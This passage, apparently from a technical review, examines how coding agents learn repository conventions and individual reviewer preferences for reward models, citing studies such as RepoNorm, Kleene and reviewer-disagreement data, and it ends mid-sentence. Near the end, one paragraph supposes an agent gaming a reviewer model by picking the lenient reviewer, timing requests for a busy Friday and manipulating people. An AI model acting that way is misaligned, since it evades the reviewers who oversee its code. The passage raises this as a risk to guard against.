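Both systems assume that a rule preserves what the reviewer meant. Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues (2026) checked this assumption in *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* for Kleene, a reviewing tool they built at the Japanese company GA technologies. To find out what a general model doesn't already know, Kleene hides a past human comment, gives the model the same code change, and lets it try up to three times. If the model never produces an equivalent comment, Kleene drafts a rule from the human one. Of the 974 discussions with a recorded test, the model failed on 627, or about 64%. Many reviewers' comments therefore make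 points that a general model would not have raised on its own, though these could be conventions, tastes or mistakes.

The rules often went beyond what the reviewers had said. Asada and colleagues took 12 rules that Kleene had later cited in its comments and split them into 56 clauses. Only 2 clauses were explicit in the original discussion. Another 38 added conditions to something a reviewer had said, and 16 had no source that the researchers could find. For example, one reviewer suggested setting a minimum and a maximum for the number of items in a list. The rule included this suggestion but also warned that unlimited lists can slow the system down or let an attacker overload it. Two months later, Kleene cited the rule when it flagged a notification inside a loop. The developer fixed the code, so the comment may well have been useful, but the reviewer had never asked for a check on notifications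 in loops.

Over 65 days, 464 rules had a chance to apply. Kleene cited 259 of them, showed developers comments based on 195, and recorded code changes after comments based on 94. An uncited rule may be useless, or the situation it covers may not have come up yet. A citation is also weak evidence that a rule is useful, because 45 of 79 further comments that cited the 12 rules didn't ask for a change.

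Asada and colleagues also used 20 constructed test changes to compare the rules with the original discussions. Ten of the changes called for a comment. The model caught all 10 with the rule and 8 with the unedited discussion, a difference too small to mean much. If further tests also show little difference, a project could skip the rewriting and show the model its old reviews, so that the record contains only what reviewers wrote. Atlassian did something close to this when it retrieved past pull requests.

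### Learning from the repository

He and colleagues built RepoNorm, a system that reads the repository before any coding task begins and learns its norms from there instead of from reviewers. It stores each norm in four parts: the rule, its scope (which files it governs), the condition that triggers it, and any exception. The sentence "For new tests, use pytest" becomes the rule "use pytest", the scope "files in the tests folder" and the condition "when adding new tests", with no exception. Without the condition, an agent might start rewriting all the old tests.

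RepoNorm takes some norms from documents and settings files and infers others from the code, where a pattern seen in a few places may not be general. In Jinja, for example, a filter is a function that transforms a value in a template. Two filters returned a special "undefined" value for an empty list, so RepoNorm's first hypothesis was that every filter that reduces a list to a single value does the same. It then searched the filters for counterexamples. The filters that return the first, last, smallest, largest or a random item fit the rule, but the one that adds up a list returns zero and the one that joins text returns an empty string. RepoNorm therefore narrowed the rule to filters that pick an item from the list. It didn't count two of the supporting filters as separate evidence, because they share the same code.

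Finally, RepoNorm checks each norm against all the evidence, including the code's history when the current version leaves a question open. It then accepts the norm, rejects it or leaves it for a person to review. It labels accepted norms as required, recommended or merely observed, and sorts them by the files they apply to, so an agent can look up the ones it needs.

He and colleagues tested the result on 121 tasks with three models. For each model, they compared agents with the norms to agents without extra guidance. The figures show the average share of applicable norms that the agents followed.

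| Model | All norms, without | All norms, with | Contribution norms, without | Contribution norms, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 65.6% | 72.6% | 33.8% | 49.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 63.9% | 68.7% | 32.2% | 43.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 57.6% | 63.4% | 25.3% | 33.3% |

Almost all of the gain came from contribution norms, which cover things like tests, documentation, style and changelog entries. Compliance with norms on how the code behaves showed no clear change, and two of the models already followed about 95% of those norms without help. This also explains why functional success rose, but not by a statistically significant amount. An agent can pass every test without a changelog entry, so learning to write one shouldn't raise its test score.

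Ordinary repository documentation generated by another system didn't consistently raise compliance. It seems to help to tell the agent what the project requires of it, rather than give it more to read about the project.

The norms were mostly accurate but far from complete. He and colleagues sampled 300 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra judged 86% to be correct in every part. Its verdicts mostly matched those of two human reviewers. But the accepted norms fully covered only 35 of the 160 that mattered for the tasks, or 21.88%. When a second model reviewed the undecided norms and accepted more of them, coverage rose to 52.5% and precision fell to about 75%. Even with DeepSeek, the best of the three models, only 10 of 121 patches made with RepoNorm passed all the tests and followed all the norms, compared with 4 without it.

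The test used six fairly small Python repositories, and He and colleagues drew up the list of relevant norms themselves with help from models. RepoNorm can also miss conventions that the review-based systems can learn, because a maintainer may insist on something that shows up only in reviews and not in the documents or code.

### Do instruction files work?

RepoNorm's norms are a more careful version of the instruction files that developers already write by hand for many projects. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether those files help agents solve tasks. They collected 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python repositories whose developers had written such a file, and ran four agents on the tasks with the developers' file, with a model-written file, and with no file. Developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, which could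 easily be chance. Model-written files lowered it by 2%, which could also be chance, and raised the cost of each task by 23%.

The instructions changed the agents' behavior. Agents used uv, a Python package manager, an average of 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when the file didn't. They also ran more tests and read more files, which accounts for much of the extra cost. Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that files should include only what an agent needs and can't find elsewhere, such as non-standard practices.

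The test measured only whether the code worked, so it would not have caught the missing changelog entry in Jinja. Some people still cite its result as evidence that instruction files are useless. The finding that agents follow their instructions is more relevant to conventions.

Agents don't follow a project's conventions completely, though. Dang and colleagues tested agents in two settings. In one, they told agents where to find the project's documentation and asked them to look there first, but the agents searched it in only 28.9% of runs. In the other, agents had a local file with all the requirements already extracted, and compliance improved by 8.75% on average. Many violations remained, so finding the rules is only part of the difficulty.

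### Text or weights

The alternative to written rules is to train the conventions into the model. Training a separate copy of a large model for each repository would be expensive, so developers usually train a small adapter instead. In the common method, called LoRA, the original weights W stay fixed and the model uses

W + B · A

where B and A are two thin matrices that together hold far fewer numbers than W. Each repository has its own B and A, and everything else is shared.

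*Code2LoRA* (2026) describes a way to make such an adapter without a separate training run for each repository. A fixed model turns each file into a list of numbers that summarises it, and a formula combines these lists into one summary of the repository. A second network, trained on many repositories, converts that summary into the adapter's weights. One version also processes later code changes in sequence, so the adapter can be updated as the project changes.

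Training needs many examples, while a written rule can start from one comment. *SERA* (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on artificially generated tasks from a single repository. On Django, the model needed about 8,000 worked examples to match the larger model that had produced them. *SWE-smith* (2025) used 700 examples from SymPy, a mathematics library, to raise a model's success on later SymPy tasks from 33.3% to 42.4%, with a slight loss on other repositories. That gain amounts to about two tasks, since there were only 22 in the test. Most repositories have far too few reviews for this kind of training, so their adapters would have to learn from the code or from artificial tasks.

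Both tests also measured whether the code worked. They show that a model can become familiar with a repository, but not that it learns to write the required changelog entry. An adapter trained on finished code might never learn that the entry is required.

When a project changes a convention, someone can edit a written rule in a minute, but an adapter needs new training or, with the sequential version of Code2LoRA, enough new code changes to shift it. Written rules also go stale if nobody maintains them. He et al. note that RepoNorm's norms become outdated as the repository changes, although producing a fresh set took only about nine minutes on average. At GA technologies, people deleted only one rule during the 65 days, even though Kleene never cited 205 of the 464. The July framework avoids removing rules on principle. Among the systems described here, Bugbot best addresses this problem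 by disabling rules automatically, provided that developers react to bad comments rather than ignore them.

A maintainer can read a written rule, see where it came from and delete it. With an adapter, the team would have to study the code it produces to infer what it had learned. To remove one bad pattern, they would have to retrain the adapter or switch it off and lose the good patterns too. Written rules also make it clear which one applies when two conflict. In *OpenCodeReview* (2026), a rule stored in the project's repository overrides a developer's personal rules, which override the tool's defaults.

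Storing conventions in an adapter's weights has the advantage of adding nothing to the text the model must read, whereas agents with RepoNorm's norms used about 34% more tokens than agents without them. An agent is also more likely to overlook a rule as the list in its context grows. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) tests a possible remedy in which the agent gets a short hint and looks up the relevant page when needed, instead of loading the whole file every time.

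For most projects, storing conventions as text currently looks better than training an adapter. Text works with little data, people can correct it, and it isn't tied to one model. RepoNorm used one model to write its norms, and agents running on three other models followed more of the project's requirements when given those norms. Adapters make more sense for a company with a few very large repositories and enough use to justify the training. A shared reward model that is given each project's written rules can also learn from all projects at once how to check a patch against whichever rules it receives.

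### When a convention is bad

The main objection to learning a project's conventions is that they can be bad, and a model that learns them will spread them. Suppose again that Q's code has ignored failed lookups for years. RepoNorm might accept this as a norm, since it would find many functions that fit the pattern and no counterexamples, and it doesn't check whether a pattern is good. Bugbot could go wrong in a similar way. If it flagged ignored failures, Q's developers would downvote the comments, and it would learn to stop making them. According to the July paper, an incorrect rule amplifies errors because the agent treats it as authoritative in every later session.

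This problem is serious, but it affects fewer cases than it seems to. A convention that looks wrong to an outsider is often right for its project. Error values are right in Q, for example, because the calling code expects them. A codebase that handles errors in one mediocre way is usually safer than one that uses two good but incompatible ways.

RepoNorm labels whether a convention is a written requirement or a pattern observed in the code, which suggests how a reward should treat each. Maintainers have at least had the chance to think about a requirement they wrote down, so the reward should normally follow it on matters such as naming, commit messages or error style. An observed pattern could break ties between two equal patches, but it shouldn't outweigh a clear objection from the shared reward. Security and data loss need stronger protection, since a team can write down a bad rule too.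 OpenCodeReview has a mode that adds the project's rules to its built-in checks instead of replacing them, though the model still has to resolve any contradictions between the two.

Even for ignored errors, an outright ban would be too strict. The developer who told CodeRabbit that a prototype needed no error handling had a reason. A reviewer could raise the problem once and let the team record an exception, with its scope and reason. This would respect the team's decision and give the next maintainer a record to question.

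## The case for modelling each reviewer

P has no rule on whether a function should use Ana's short helpers or Ben's inline code, so learning P's conventions doesn't settle the question. Reviewer-conditioned learning lets the reward differ between reviewers.

Modelling each reviewer is the least tested of the main answers. A brief literature search found no reward model trained per reviewer on code review data. *Leveraging Reviewer Experience in Code Review Comment Generation* (Lin and Thongtanunam, 2024) came closest, but it gives experienced reviewers more influence over a model and doesn't model what each reviewer wants. The evidence therefore comes from work on chat assistants, text summaries, simulated robots and food choices, plus a few studies of how individual developers rate code.

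### The argument against averaging people

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026), a position paper from June, makes the general case for modelling individuals. It argues that people can disagree without anyone being wrong. For example, some users want a technical idea explained with a short definition, and others want worked examples. Training on pooled judgements treats this difference as noise and fits the model to an average user who may not exist. If 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer caveats, the model learns to be direct with everyone. Someone in the minority on formality, length and style gets a model that doesn't suit them on any of the three.

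She adds that a pooled reward can't distinguish agreement from an even split. If Ana and Ben review equally often, the helper version and the inline version get about the same score, just as they would if neither reviewer cared.

Her theoretical support is Arrow's impossibility theorem, which concerns rules for turning individual rankings of three or more options into one group ranking. No such rule can meet four conditions at once:

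- The group ranking never runs in a circle.
- If everyone prefers a to b, so does the group.
- The group's order of a and b depends only on how individuals order those two.
- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

Gârbacea uses the theorem only as "conceptual motivation", because it covers rankings of separate options, whereas a reward model fits continuous scores to probabilities. The theorem also doesn't apply to Ana and Ben's choice between two versions, because majority voting meets all four conditions when there are only two options. She draws a more modest conclusion, that every way of combining preferences gives something up and that deciding what to give up is a value choice. That seems right, since Ana and Ben tie with one vote each and somebody has to decide how to break the tie.

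She also concludes that principled aggregation is impossible, which goes too far. A project may have good reasons to give its maintainers more say than occasional contributors, and such a rule is principled, though not neutral.

Gârbacea answers several objections. She argues that small adapters make a model for each person affordable, and cites a system that serves thousands of adapters on one graphics processor. She also argues that some preferences, such as communication style, are fairly stable and others should depend on the situation, in response to the objection that preferences are too unstable to learn. Ben's choices on Monday and Friday would be an example of preferences that depend on the situation. She also cites gains of 15% to 30% from personalisation on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised writing tasks.

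Her most attractive claim is that personalisation helps people with unusual preferences without making anything worse for the majority. This is plausible in chat, where each user gets a separate answer, but in code review P merges one version of the function and everyone on the project has to work with it.

### One reward per person

The simplest personalised reward gives each reviewer i a separate set of weights:

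r_i(x, a) = φ(x, a) · θ_i

Here φ(x, a) is a list of numbers describing the code, the same for all reviewers, and θ_i lists reviewer i's weights. The dot means the model multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. Suppose φ has two entries, one for whether the code uses short helpers and one for whether it has tests. If Ana's weights are (2, 1) and Ben's are (−2, 1), both prefer tested code. If two versions both have tests and only one uses short helpers, that version scores 2 higher for Ana and 2 lower for Ben, so the model predicts that Ana will pick it 88% of the time and Ben 12%.

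In practice the list comes from inside a language model and is much longer. Liu and colleagues report that it has 4,096 entries for a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Fifty comments from one reviewer aren't enough to determine 4,096 weights.

Low-rank sharing deals with this by assuming that reviewers differ in only a few ways. Liu and colleagues give a version from Lee et al. in which the score is

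r(v, x, a) = vᵀ Θ φ(x, a)

where v is a list of facts about the reviewer and Θ is a table of weights that all reviewers share. Low rank means that Θ is the product of two thin tables. One turns the facts about the reviewer into a handful of tastes, and the other turns the 4,096 numbers into the same handful of code traits. The score adds up each taste times its trait. With ten facts per reviewer and five tastes, the model has 5 × (10 + 4,096) = 20,530 weights in total. Separate weights for 1,000 reviewers would come to about 4.1 million. Every reviewer's comparisons help to fit the shared tables, and a new reviewer gets a prediction before leaving a single comment.

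The weakness is in v. If it includes only things like experience and team, Ana and Ben look the same and get the same reward. To tell them apart, v has to include something about their past choices.

Clustering is a compromise between training one reward model for everyone and training one for each person. Trainers fit a few reward models and assign each person to the one that best explains their choices. In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) tried clustering on human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. They learned a short list of numbers for each of 21 raters, used these to split the raters into two groups, and trained a reward model for each group. These models picked the preferred summary 53.2% and 52.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for one model trained on everyone.

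Those gains are tiny, and Shashidhar and colleagues give no error bars. All three models also do barely better than chance, so they had learned little about anyone. Even a real gain would be hard to interpret, because a group whose choices are easier to predict could score above the overall average without any personalisation. Scoring the shared model on each group separately would have shown whether that happened.

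### Learning a new reviewer from a few examples

New people join projects all the time, and retraining for each of them would be slow. In-context adaptation instead gives a model the newcomer's past choices as part of its input. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, analyse a simplified one-layer model of this kind. Its prediction is

P(picks b over a) = σ( (1/M) Σ z_j · (Δ_jᵀ U Δ) )

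where M is the number of past choices, Δ_j is the difference between the descriptions of the two options in choice j, z_j is +1 or −1 depending on which one the person picked, and Δ is the difference for the new pair. U is a table learned from other people. In effect, each past choice votes on the new one, and its vote counts for more if the two pairs differ in similar ways.

Sun and colleagues prove that this model can stay wrong about some new people however many choices it is given. Averaging the choices compresses strong preferences more than weak ones, and no single table U can undo that for every possible person. Although they present this as a limit of binary choices, it looks more like a limit of the simplified model, because ordinary logistic regression would recover a person's weights from enough varied binary choices.

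One approach is to record how long each choice took, on the theory that people decide quickly when they care a lot. Under a standard model of decision-making, the score difference between two options equals the average choice divided by twice the average response time, so choices and response times together show how strong a preference is. In a simulation with GPT-2, a small language model, accuracy without response times was 92.5% for new people similar to those in training and 69.4% for people unlike them. With response times, it was 90.5% and 87.5%.

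Another test used real data from 42 people choosing between pairs of foods. Given 16 past choices as examples, the model correctly predicted 63.1% of an unfamiliar group's choices without response times and 70.5% with them.

Code review has no usable response times, because a comment's timestamp shows when the reviewer posted it, and the pull request may have waited two days in a queue before that. The theory also averages over several people with identical preferences, but P has only one person with Ana's preferences. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that response times may be hard to collect.

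Revision requests are a better match for what code review records. Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026), in *UPSHIFT*, study chat users who ask for changes such as a shorter answer or a missing derivation. For each conversation, they subtract the model's internal representation of its first reply from that of its revised reply. They average these differences over the user's conversations and add a constant multiple of the average to the model's internal state when it answers that user's next question. The averaging is meant to cancel out one-off corrections and keep what the user repeatedly asks for.

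Wang and colleagues tested this on 40 simulated users built from public LinkedIn profiles. Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, judged which answer each user would prefer. On new topics, the best setting raised an 8-billion-parameter model's Elo rating, a score computed from wins and losses, from 1364 to 1605. On the usual Elo scale, the adjusted answer would therefore win about 80% of the time. This is a large effect, but the test included no human users.

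The same procedure could run on Ana's reviews, comparing the code before and after each of her requests. Ana also enforces P's conventions and catches bugs, so her average would mix those with her taste. Subtracting the average for all of P's reviewers would remove most of what she shares with them.

### Personal policies from anonymous feedback

Some preference data has no names attached. Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, try to learn personal behaviour from such data, for simulated robots and vehicles. Their method has four steps:

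1. Turn each recorded run of the robot into a list of numbers, and subtract the rejected run's list from the preferred run's.
2. Use principal component analysis, a standard way to find the main directions in which data vary, to extract a few directions w₁, w₂ and so on. Keep each direction and its opposite, since one user may want what another dislikes.
3. Ask a new user to compare some pairs, and give each direction a weight that is higher the better that direction alone predicts the answers.
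4. Add up the weighted directions to get the user's reward, and train a policy (the program that controls the robot) to maximise it.

The weight in step 3 is proportional to exp(average of log σ(w · Δ)), where Δ is the preferred run's list minus the rejected run's, so a direction that often predicts the wrong answer gets little weight.

Kalra and colleagues gave each user one objective. In the kitchen tasks, for example, one user wants the robot to open the microwave and another wants it to move the kettle. The table compares a single shared reward with their method, both without and with the identities of the people giving feedback.

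| Kitchen test | Shared reward | Anonymous | With identities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tasks: preferences predicted | 50.0% | 90.4% | 100% |
| Two tasks: robot succeeds | 27% | 33% | 83% |
| Four tasks: preferences predicted | 55.3% | 72.2% | 78.4% |
| Four tasks: robot succeeds | 0% | 5% | 66% |

Without identities, the method predicted preferences far better than the shared reward did, but robots trained on its predictions hardly did better than those trained on the shared reward. The anonymous version did well on an easier task, reaching for a target, where it earned 28.6 points against 16.7 for the shared reward and 31.7 with identities. A reward model can therefore be good at predicting which of two options a person picks and still be a poor target for training, which is a reason to be careful with even accurate reviewer models.

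Most code review records include the reviewer's name, so the version with identities is the relevant one. The anonymous version would matter for a company that removes names to protect its staff. In both versions, the users were much simpler than reviewers. Each wanted one thing, and nobody else had to cook in the kitchen afterwards, whereas other people have to work with the code a reviewer approves.

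### Predicting how one developer will rate code

Researchers have tested personalisation on code, though with readability ratings instead of reviews. *Towards the Readability of LLM-Generated Codes through Multitask Representation Engineering* (2026) gives an example of the problem, in which code rewritten to satisfy three users still needs work according to a fourth.

Vitale, Guglielmi and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Code Readability Assessment*, measured the limits of a shared standard. They used two sets of Java code that people had rated from 1 to 5. In one, 9 students rated 200 methods, and in the other, 120 people, mostly students, rated 100 short snippets. They grouped the ratings into "unreadable", "neutral" and "readable" and tested how well a model could predict each person's label. They scored the predictions by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how often a predicted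 label is right with how many of the true cases the model finds.

Even an ideal shared model, one that always gives the majority's label, averaged only 0.53 on the methods and 0.39 on the snippets, so a personal model could do much better.

One study showed GPT-4o three snippets with the developer's own labels and asked it to label the rest. It scored slightly lower than an older shared model built on hand-designed features. On the methods, GPT-4o scored 0.38 against 0.39. On the snippets, it scored 0.34 or 0.35, depending on how the examples were chosen, against 0.37. But the older model had learned from other developers' ratings, while GPT-4o had seen only three ratings, so it is fairer to compare GPT-4o with and without the personal examples. On the methods, its score rose from 0.35 to 0.38 with the examples, which hints that they helped a little.

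Vitale and colleagues then checked whether individual raters contradicted themselves. They took 384 pairs of ratings from each dataset, each pair by one person, and looked for a feature of the code that could explain the difference between the two ratings. They found none for 32% of the pairs of snippets and 23% of the pairs of methods. Averaging over many raters hides such inconsistencies, but a personal model with three examples has too few to average them out. These figures may overstate the problem for code review, where a reviewer judges two versions of the same code rather than two unrelated pieces.

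Hiraki, Hamamoto and colleagues (2024), in *Personalization of Code Readability Evaluation Based on LLM Using Collaborative Filtering*, had more success on the same 200 methods. They fitted a correction for each rater that adjusts ChatGPT's readability score to predict that rater's. For a new person, they used the correction of the rater whose scores on 30 methods were most similar to that person's. The average error on the 1-to-5 scale was 1.05 for ChatGPT alone, 0.92 with a randomly chosen rater's correction, and 0.82 with the most similar rater's.

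More than half of that improvement came from using any human's correction, so that part is not evidence for personalisation. Part of the rest may come from differences in how harshly people rate. Hiraki and colleagues' method worked when they measured similarity by distance, which counts differences in overall level, but the error rose to 1.09 when they used cosine similarity, which mostly ignores level. With only nine raters, this explanation is a guess. Harshness helps predict a rating, but it cancels out of the Bradley–Terry formula, which uses only differences between scores.

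A newer dataset comes closer to Ana and Ben's disagreement, which is roughly about modularity. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) had 73 experts rate their preferences on about 3,000 pairs of Python snippets that differ in complexity, commenting, modularity or readability. Language models rated the same pairs more extremely than the experts and often disagreed with them. The models' preferences also often reversed when they saw the code instead of a description of it. This is a reason for caution about using simulated reviewers as a cheap way to train a reviewer model.

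### If either Ana or Ben may review

Suppose trainers overcame these problems and had an accurate reward for each of P's maintainers. An agent now has to write a function, and it doesn't yet know who will review it. Say the helper version scores 1 with Ana and −1 with Ben, and the inline version the reverse. A third version, which splits the function once at a natural boundary, scores 0.3 with both. The numbers are invented. If Ana reviews with probability p, the expected scores are

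helpers: 2p − 1; inline: 1 − 2p; one split: 0.3

The single split is best when each maintainer reviews half the time. The helpers are best when Ana reviews more than 65% of the time, and the inline version is best when she reviews less than 35%.

When the reviewer is unknown, a personalised reward becomes an average again, weighted by how often each person reviews. Gârbacea's point about value choices then applies to personalisation too, because weighting by review frequency favours whoever has the most time to review. P could instead weight its maintainers equally, or give more weight to the people who will have to maintain the function. The advantage over pooling is that the weights are explicit, so the team can argue about them.

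If the agent does know that Ana will review, under the formula it should write helpers. That would usually be a mistake, because Ben may have to fix the function next year, and Ana may have left by then. If the agent always wrote for its reviewer, P's code would switch between two styles depending on who reviewed each change, which would make it harder for every later reader to follow.

Gârbacea's framework supports this conclusion. She wants to personalise behaviour that mainly affects the user and keep behaviour that affects other people universal. Her examples of the first kind include style and format, but she has chat answers in mind, which one person reads. The style of merged code affects everyone who works on it, so it should be universal. An agent can reasonably personalise a script that only Ana will run, or the text around a change, such as by giving Ana a one-line summary of a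 pull request and Ben a full explanation.

For shared code in P, the agent should match the file it is editing. If the file doesn't settle the question, the single split is a sensible default because neither maintainer is likely to send it back. If the question keeps coming up, Ana and Ben should agree on a rule and write it down.

There is also too little data to model most reviewers well. Reviews are spread very unevenly, so only a few people would get good models. Hiraki and colleagues needed 30 ratings on one question, readability, to find a similar rater, whereas 30 of Ben's review comments might include only four about function length.

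### Predicting objections without training on them

A reviewer model has a more limited use that avoids most of these problems. A shared or project-conditioned reward determines what the agent writes, and the reviewer model only predicts who will object to it. Suppose it predicts an 80% chance that Ana will ask for a function to be split and a 10% chance that Ben will. The agent leaves the function as it is and explains in the pull request that the steps share too many variables to separate cleanly. Ana can still disagree, but she doesn't have to ask why the function wasn't split.

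Predictions like these could also help distinguish a reviewer's taste from a project's convention. If the model predicts that all five of a project's maintainers would object to something, the project probably has an unwritten rule against it, which is worth proposing as an explicit rule. If it predicts that only Ana would object, a tool like Bugbot shouldn't turn her comments into a rule for the whole team.

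None of the studies above tests this use, but it doesn't require the model to be as accurate. An inaccurate prediction makes the agent write an unnecessary sentence, while an inaccurate training target affects all the code it writes. This use also fits the evidence from Kalra and colleagues, whose anonymous method predicted preferences much better than it produced the preferred behaviour. A test would compare the model's predictions of Ana's objections with predictions based only on how often she objects, because if the model's are no better, it has learned only how strict she is.

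The separation is easy to lose, however. If an agent keeps revising its code until the model predicts no objection, it is optimising for Ana's taste again, even though nobody trained it to do so. An agent that can choose its reviewer might send every long function to Ben. Worse, it might learn that Ben approves almost anything on a busy Friday and wait until then. Gârbacea's critics raise the same worry about personalised chatbots, that a detailed model of a person can be used to manipulate them. A team that uses reviewer predictions should therefore not use them to choose reviewers or time requests, and should show each reviewer what the model predicts about them.

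## Whether reviewer disagreement is noise or a real difference

Modelling two reviewers, Ana and Ben, separately makes sense only if they would disagree in the same way next month. If they disagree because each is inconsistent, pooling their reviews is right, since their errors cancel out and separate models would fit noise. If the disagreement depends on the project or the reviewer, pooling discards information that would help predict their verdicts.

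We can't tell from the disagreement rate alone whether reviewers disagree because of noise or a real difference. Suppose Ana and Ben each approve patches at random, independently, with probability 0.8. They will reach different verdicts on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of patches on average. Now suppose instead that both are perfectly consistent, and that 32% of patches raise the question of whether to split a function. If Ana always approves these patches, Ben always refuses them, and they agree on the rest, they will also differ on 32%. We could distinguish the two cases by having Ana review the same patches again. In the first case she would contradict her earlier verdict on about 32% of them, and in the second she never would.

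### Opposing scores in OpenStack and Qt

The largest count of open disagreement comes from human review before coding agents. *Code Reviews with Divergent Review Scores* (Hirao, McIntosh and colleagues, 2021) covers patches that four projects received between 2011 and January 2018. The projects were Nova and Neutron from OpenStack, and QtBase and Qt Creator from Qt, a framework for building applications with graphical interfaces. All four used Gerrit's scale from −2 to +2, on which only core reviewers could give −2 or +2.

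Hirao and colleagues counted a patch as divergent if one reviewer gave a positive score and another gave a negative score to the same revision. If a reviewer later changed a score, they kept the first one, and they ignored scores of 0.

| Project | All patches | Patches with several reviewers | Divergent patches | Divergent share of patches with several reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova | 25,901 | 21,224 | 6,703 | 32% |
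| Neutron | 12,350 | 9,936 | 3,696 | 37% |
| QtBase | 37,974 | 12,459 | 2,329 | 19% |
| Qt Creator | 37,587 | 6,075 | 905 | 15% |

The study's main range of 15% to 37% is therefore a share of patches with more than one reviewer. Across the four projects, 13,633 of the 49,694 such patches (27%) were divergent. Divergent patches make up only 12% of all patches, but that figure is no better as a rate of disagreement, because a patch with one reviewer could not diverge.

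OpenStack could have higher rates of divergent scores even if its reviewers were no more divided, because its patches attract more reviewers. It normally requires two +2 scores before a patch is merged, while Qt requires one. Among patches without divergent scores, the average was about four reviewers in Nova and Neutron and a little over two in the Qt projects. If every reviewer independently objected to one patch in ten, two reviewers would split on 18% of patches and four would split on 34%. These figures are close to the real ones, even though the calculation assumes no lasting differences between reviewers. Reviewers with firm, opposing tastes could produce the same figures, so the rates are consistent with both noise and real differences.

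The projects merged most patches with divergent scores, including an average of 71% of those whose opposing scores were equally strong. Merge rates ranged across projects from 43% to 58% when a −2 followed a +2, and from 75% to 94% when the +2 came second. If the two scores were independent judgments of a patch's quality, their order wouldn't matter, so the later score often reflects a reply to the earlier one or a change in circumstances.

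To find out why reviewers diverged, Hirao and colleagues read the discussions of 630 randomly chosen patches from Nova and QtBase that had received only +1 and −1. In 407 of them (65%), they found no actual disagreement; typically, the reviewer who gave −1 had spotted a problem that the other had missed. If the same share held for all such patches in the four projects, the overall rate of disagreement would fall from 27% to about 18%. These cases also don't fit well with the idea of noise that averages out, because the −1 usually came from the better-informed reviewer, and giving both scores equal weight discards what that reviewer knew.

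They also read all 305 patches in the same two projects that had received both a +2 and a −2, and only 12 were false alarms. But many of these disputes had little to do with the code. In 61% of the Nova patches that were merged after such a split, the objection went away without any change to the patch, mostly because of the release schedule. In one case a core reviewer blocked an approved patch because it came too late in the release cycle, then withdrew the −2 after the release. Among abandoned patches with the same split, 54% in Nova and 61% in QtBase had run into outside problems, such as another patch that already fixed the bug. A reward model trained on these scores would learn to penalise sound code because it was submitted late in the release cycle, which neither the project's coding conventions nor the reviewer's identity would explain.

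Some of the disputes were real. On one QtBase patch, one reviewer gave +2 and another gave −2, saying the patch had to cover more before it could be merged. They argued about its scope for five days without agreeing. A month later the author, who had contributed several patches before, abandoned it and never submitted another.

The study also offers weak evidence that disagreement depends on the reviewer. Hirao and colleagues looked at the five most active reviewers in each project, and 16 of the 20 were more likely to give a −2 after positive scores than a +2 after negative ones. The other four, who never gave a −2 after positive scores, were all senior members with a managerial role who seemed to join late to push through important work. So some reviewers do consistently behave differently from others, but here the difference seems to come from their job. A model that learned this difference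 as personal taste would predict well until somebody else took over the role. The comparison also doesn't adjust for which patches each reviewer chose to look at.

### Merged patches under a second review

A second verdict on the same patch is more direct evidence on this question, and METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, collected some in a March 2026 study. The study mainly tested whether maintainers would merge AI-written patches that pass a benchmark's automated tests. Four maintainers, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn and one each from the documentation generator Sphinx and the testing tool pytest, reviewed 296 patches by AI agents without knowing whether a human or a model had written them.

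METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had already merged months or years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these patches. But on average they rated them about 90% of the way to mergeable, and they rated about 85% of them at least 80% of the way.

With 47 patches, the 68% is itself uncertain. The usual approximation for a 95% interval is

0.68 ± 1.96 × √(0.68 × 0.32 / 47) = 0.68 ± 0.13

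which gives a range from about 55% to 81%. The formula treats the 47 verdicts as independent, although they came from four people, so the uncertainty about maintainers in general is larger.

METR's study doesn't show that maintainers disagree with each other about a third of the time, because it doesn't measure disagreement between them. METR doesn't describe sending any patch to two of its maintainers. For scikit-learn, where it had two maintainers, it split the patches between them at random. That would allow a comparison of how strict the two are, but it can't show whether they would agree about any particular patch.

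The second review also took place under different conditions from the first. The projects' automatic checks were not running, so the maintainers lacked the test results and style warnings they would normally see and had to rely on METR's statement that the patches had passed a grader built from tests. METR restored the code to its historical state, but the maintainers judged the patches by today's standards, which may have changed since. They could therefore reject a patch that they accepted, or would have accepted, when it was new. Other conditions favoured acceptance. METR asked the maintainers, who may have recognised some patches that their project had already merged, to overlook missing tests.

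Another problem is that all 47 patches had already passed review. If a maintainer accepts 68% of all the patches he sees, his verdicts on these would be unrelated to the earlier decision, and the two reviews would agree no more often than expected by chance. If he normally accepts 20%, accepting 68% of the previously merged patches would be strong agreement. Distinguishing these cases would require a comparison group of human patches that the projects had rejected.

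The gap between the ratings and the verdicts is more informative. The maintainers rated most of these patches as nearly finished but still asked for changes to almost a third. METR takes this as a sign that the last steps before acceptance involve subjective judgment. Where that is the cause, a yes-or-no merge decision is an unreliable training label, because two people who see the same small flaw can make opposite decisions. Comparisons between two versions avoid the problem, because a reviewer's strictness cancels out of the Bradley–Terry formula.

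METR divides the acceptance rate for AI patches by the 68% rate for human patches, so a model whose patches maintainers accept 34% of the time scores 50%. This correction makes sense if the refusals of human patches were noise that affects AI patches equally. If the refusals came from standards that had changed, or from the missing checks, it is less clear what the 68% corrects for.

*VeeReview* comes closer to measuring agreement, though on a different question. For *VeeReview* (2026), raters labelled the same 25 pull requests according to whether each kind of design work had matching evidence of testing, for example whether unit tests backed up the design of a module. Their agreement was κ = 0.154, where

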